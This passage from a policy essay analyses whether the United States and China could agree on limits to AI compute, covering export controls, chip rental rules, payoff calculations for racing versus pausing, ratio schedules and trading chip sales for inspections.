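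The fact sheet also contains a promise of "strategic stability", but here the phrase means steady relations in general, not the concept from nuclear strategy.

Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the two countries might not be able to agree to much more than the September terms, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

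Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the rental rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On AI, Xinhua's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general call to keep it under human control. The agreement Bessent described goes little further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's summary of the meeting mentioned chips.

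Both leaders have said they want AI under control, but neither has offered to build less of it. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He presumably meant leaving it unregulated, because he also said that week that America would not be "putting on brakes".

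### Why both sides may prefer to wait

A treaty that let China catch up would be hard to defend in Washington, and one that fixed America's lead would look like containment to Beijing. Agreement is even harder if each government expects its relative position to improve without a deal. In September, Trump put the American lead at one to two years, about twice what most published measures show. Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". Beijing turned away a large supply of American chips, which makes sense if it expects Chinese ones to improve soon. Suppose Washington expects the ratio of American to Chinese compute to reach 15:1 by 2030 without a deal, and Beijing expects 4:1. A treaty at 8:1 would then look like a loss to both.

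Washington and Beijing might still sign a treaty if it made catastrophe less likely. We can estimate how much this matters using Gan's illustrative payoffs, in which a mutual pause is worth 0.9(1 + 4s) − 0.2 to a state that gets a share s of control over AI under the deal. A race is worth q(1 + 4p) − 0.8 to a state that expects to win a share p, where q is the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

With Gan's 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, q is 0.6 and a state should accept any share above 0.67p − 0.25. Even a state that was certain of winning everything would accept 42%, so two equally overconfident governments could still split control evenly. If the risk is only 15%, each state needs at least 0.94p − 0.18. If the United States then expected 90% of control and China expected 60%, they would need 67% and 39% respectively. Those shares add up to 106%, so no division would satisfy both. At that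 level of risk, a deal is possible only if the two expected shares add up to 144% or less.

The calculation leaves out cheating and any special dislike of the rival's share, both of which would make agreement harder. It suggests that the ratio may not be the main obstacle, since two governments could find an acceptable ratio if both feared a race, but might not otherwise.

### A ratio that narrows on a schedule

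Beijing might accept an unequal limit more easily if the treaty set a date for it to end. The SALT I missile freeze was unequal but lasted only five years, and the United States used that time to negotiate equal totals. Japan's 5:5:3 ratio for battleships came with no provision for moving toward equality. Plan A does move toward equality, but over a longer period than SALT I, narrowing the ratio from 10:1 to 1.75:1 by 2040.

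The table shows a faster schedule. The United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 10, American compute can grow by 50% a year, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute halves every two years.

| Year | United States | China | Ratio | American lead in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10:1 | 90 |
| 2 | 225 | 45 | 5:1 | 180 |
| 4 | 506 | 203 | 2.5:1 | 304 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 911 | 1.25:1 | 228 |

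For the first four years, China's relative position improves while America's lead in units more than triples. An American president could point to the growing lead, and Xi could point to the shrinking ratio. Neither country has to scrap any chips, though American companies would have to grow more slowly than they have been.

China would start with 2.8 million H100-equivalents. To keep to this schedule, it would have to add nearly 10 million more in two years, about twice as many as Google owned at the end of 2025. Huawei can't come close to producing that many, so most would have to come from American companies under American licences. Washington could therefore halt the schedule at 5:1 by refusing licences, whatever the treaty's terms.

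The United States would have the opposite worry near the end, when China could leave the treaty with almost equal compute. In Gan's model, a follower with more compute catches up sooner, so China's departure would become more dangerous with each step. The treaty could make each step depend on better monitoring, as Finke would raise a ceiling only when states met agreed conditions. China would then have a reason to cooperate with inspectors, but the United States could delay the next step by saying the inspections weren't good enough.

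### Chips in return for inspection

Washington could offer to relax its export controls if Beijing admitted inspectors. The H200 rule already requires some disclosure as a condition of sale, since a Chinese buyer has to describe its security measures and the exporter has to list remote users. A treaty could go further and allow sales only to declared data centres, where inspectors would count the chips and check large training runs.

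This exchange is risky for the United States because delivered chips are hard to take back and work for years, while China could turn inspectors away overnight. The United States could limit its losses by selling in small batches. If each successful round of inspections released 100,000 H200s, China would add less than 4% to its current compute by taking one batch and then expelling the inspectors.

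Rented compute would be easier to withdraw. An American licence for a Malaysian data centre could require the centre to cut off Chinese customers if inspections in China stopped. Washington closed the rental route in November without asking for anything in return, but could reopen part of it through licences. Beijing would like this arrangement less because its companies would depend on computers that the United States could switch off during a crisis.

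It's also unclear how much Beijing would give up to get older chips. It has discouraged companies from buying H200s, and in 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in another chip, which Nvidia denied having built. Chips that reported their location or enforced a training limit would arouse more suspicion. China would probably value chipmaking machines and Nvidia's newest chips more, but Washington is least willing to sell those. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line".

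Washington could also have trouble keeping its side of a deal. A president can loosen export rules without Congress, but Congress can pass laws to tighten them again. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict remote access to American chips, and Moolenaar welcomed the November rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and one analyst told CNA that this left Trump less room to keep his promises to Xi.

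### Trading limits on different things

Heather Williams's *Asymmetric Arms Control and Strategic Stability* (2019) considers another route. States with very different forces can trade a limit on one kind of weapon for a limit on another, instead of limiting the same weapon equally. The paper is about hypersonic glide vehicles, which are fast missiles that manoeuvre in flight, but the approach could apply to compute. In the Washington Naval Treaty, for example, Japan accepted fewer battleships in return for limits on American and British bases in the Pacific.

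The United States and China have already suspended export controls on different goods in exchange for each other. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted company. Ten days later China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and missiles. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side suspended its measure for a year (The Diplomat, *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’*, 2025; Blank Rome, 2025). The American suspension ran to 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The two governments later extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

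This truce is evidence that the two governments can trade different kinds of concessions without agreeing on what each is worth. But it differs greatly from arms control, because each side stopped blocking the other's purchases and neither limited anything of its own. The terms were also vague, and eleven months later the White House was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

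In a compute treaty, China might accept a smaller chip stock if the United States limited its missile defences, since Beijing worries that a state with much better AI could threaten its nuclear forces. Or China might slow the growth of its nuclear arsenal in return for chips. Either trade would involve military officials who have no say over AI policy, and critics in both countries could say their side had given up too much.

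The value of what each side gives can also change quickly. If AI progress speeds up, a limit on chips could become a far greater sacrifice than a limit on missile defences, so the state that had accepted fewer chips would want new terms. Control over supplies also loses value as the other side develops its own. The United States can open rare-earth processing plants, and China can build chip factories, though probably more slowly.

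A trade within AI would avoid some of these difficulties. The two states could accept the same per-run ceiling while keeping unequal chip stocks. Beijing could say it has the same right as Washington to train advanced models, and Washington could say it still has most of the world's compute. In Gan's model, the unequal stocks would also leave more time to respond to cheating. These terms seem the easiest for both governments to defend, especially if the stocks slowly converged. But the United States would still have to stop building larger models, and Trump has ruled that out.

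### Do export controls help or prevent a deal?

Bessent said earlier in 2026 that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. Export controls help preserve that lead and give Washington something to trade. The 2025 truce shows that China will make concessions to get a control suspended, but also that the United States will do the same, since it dropped its ownership rule to get rare earths. Each side used new restrictions to cancel the other's, and both ended up roughly where they had started.

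Critics answer that controls convince Beijing that America wants to contain it, which makes talks about limits pointless. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rental rule violated understandings between the two countries, according to VOA, and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures. But two days after the rule was announced, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which CNA says he had never done for another leader since taking office. It is impossible to tell whether the rule stopped the two from agreeing on more, because neither government had publicly proposed a limit on compute.

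The controls seem to have given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Chinese companies wanted more than 2 million H200s, but their government held most of them back. If domestic chips improve, the offer of American ones will lose value, so any leverage Washington has may be greatest now. McGuire's point is a reason to doubt this, because a China that expects to catch up will wait rather than cooperate for little in return.

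A control works as leverage only if Beijing also believes that Washington would lift it in return for something specific. Washington has not said what would end the rental rule. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the rule came out of a controversy over alleged Chinese espionage, over which Nvidia had just lost its chief executive. If he is right, the rule is a poor guide to any bargaining strategy Washington may have. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so the government could still change it as part of a deal.

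Trump may already have weakened his bargaining position. In an interview the week of the Shenzhen summit, he suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. If Beijing expects to get Blackwells anyway, it has little reason to admit inspectors in exchange for them.
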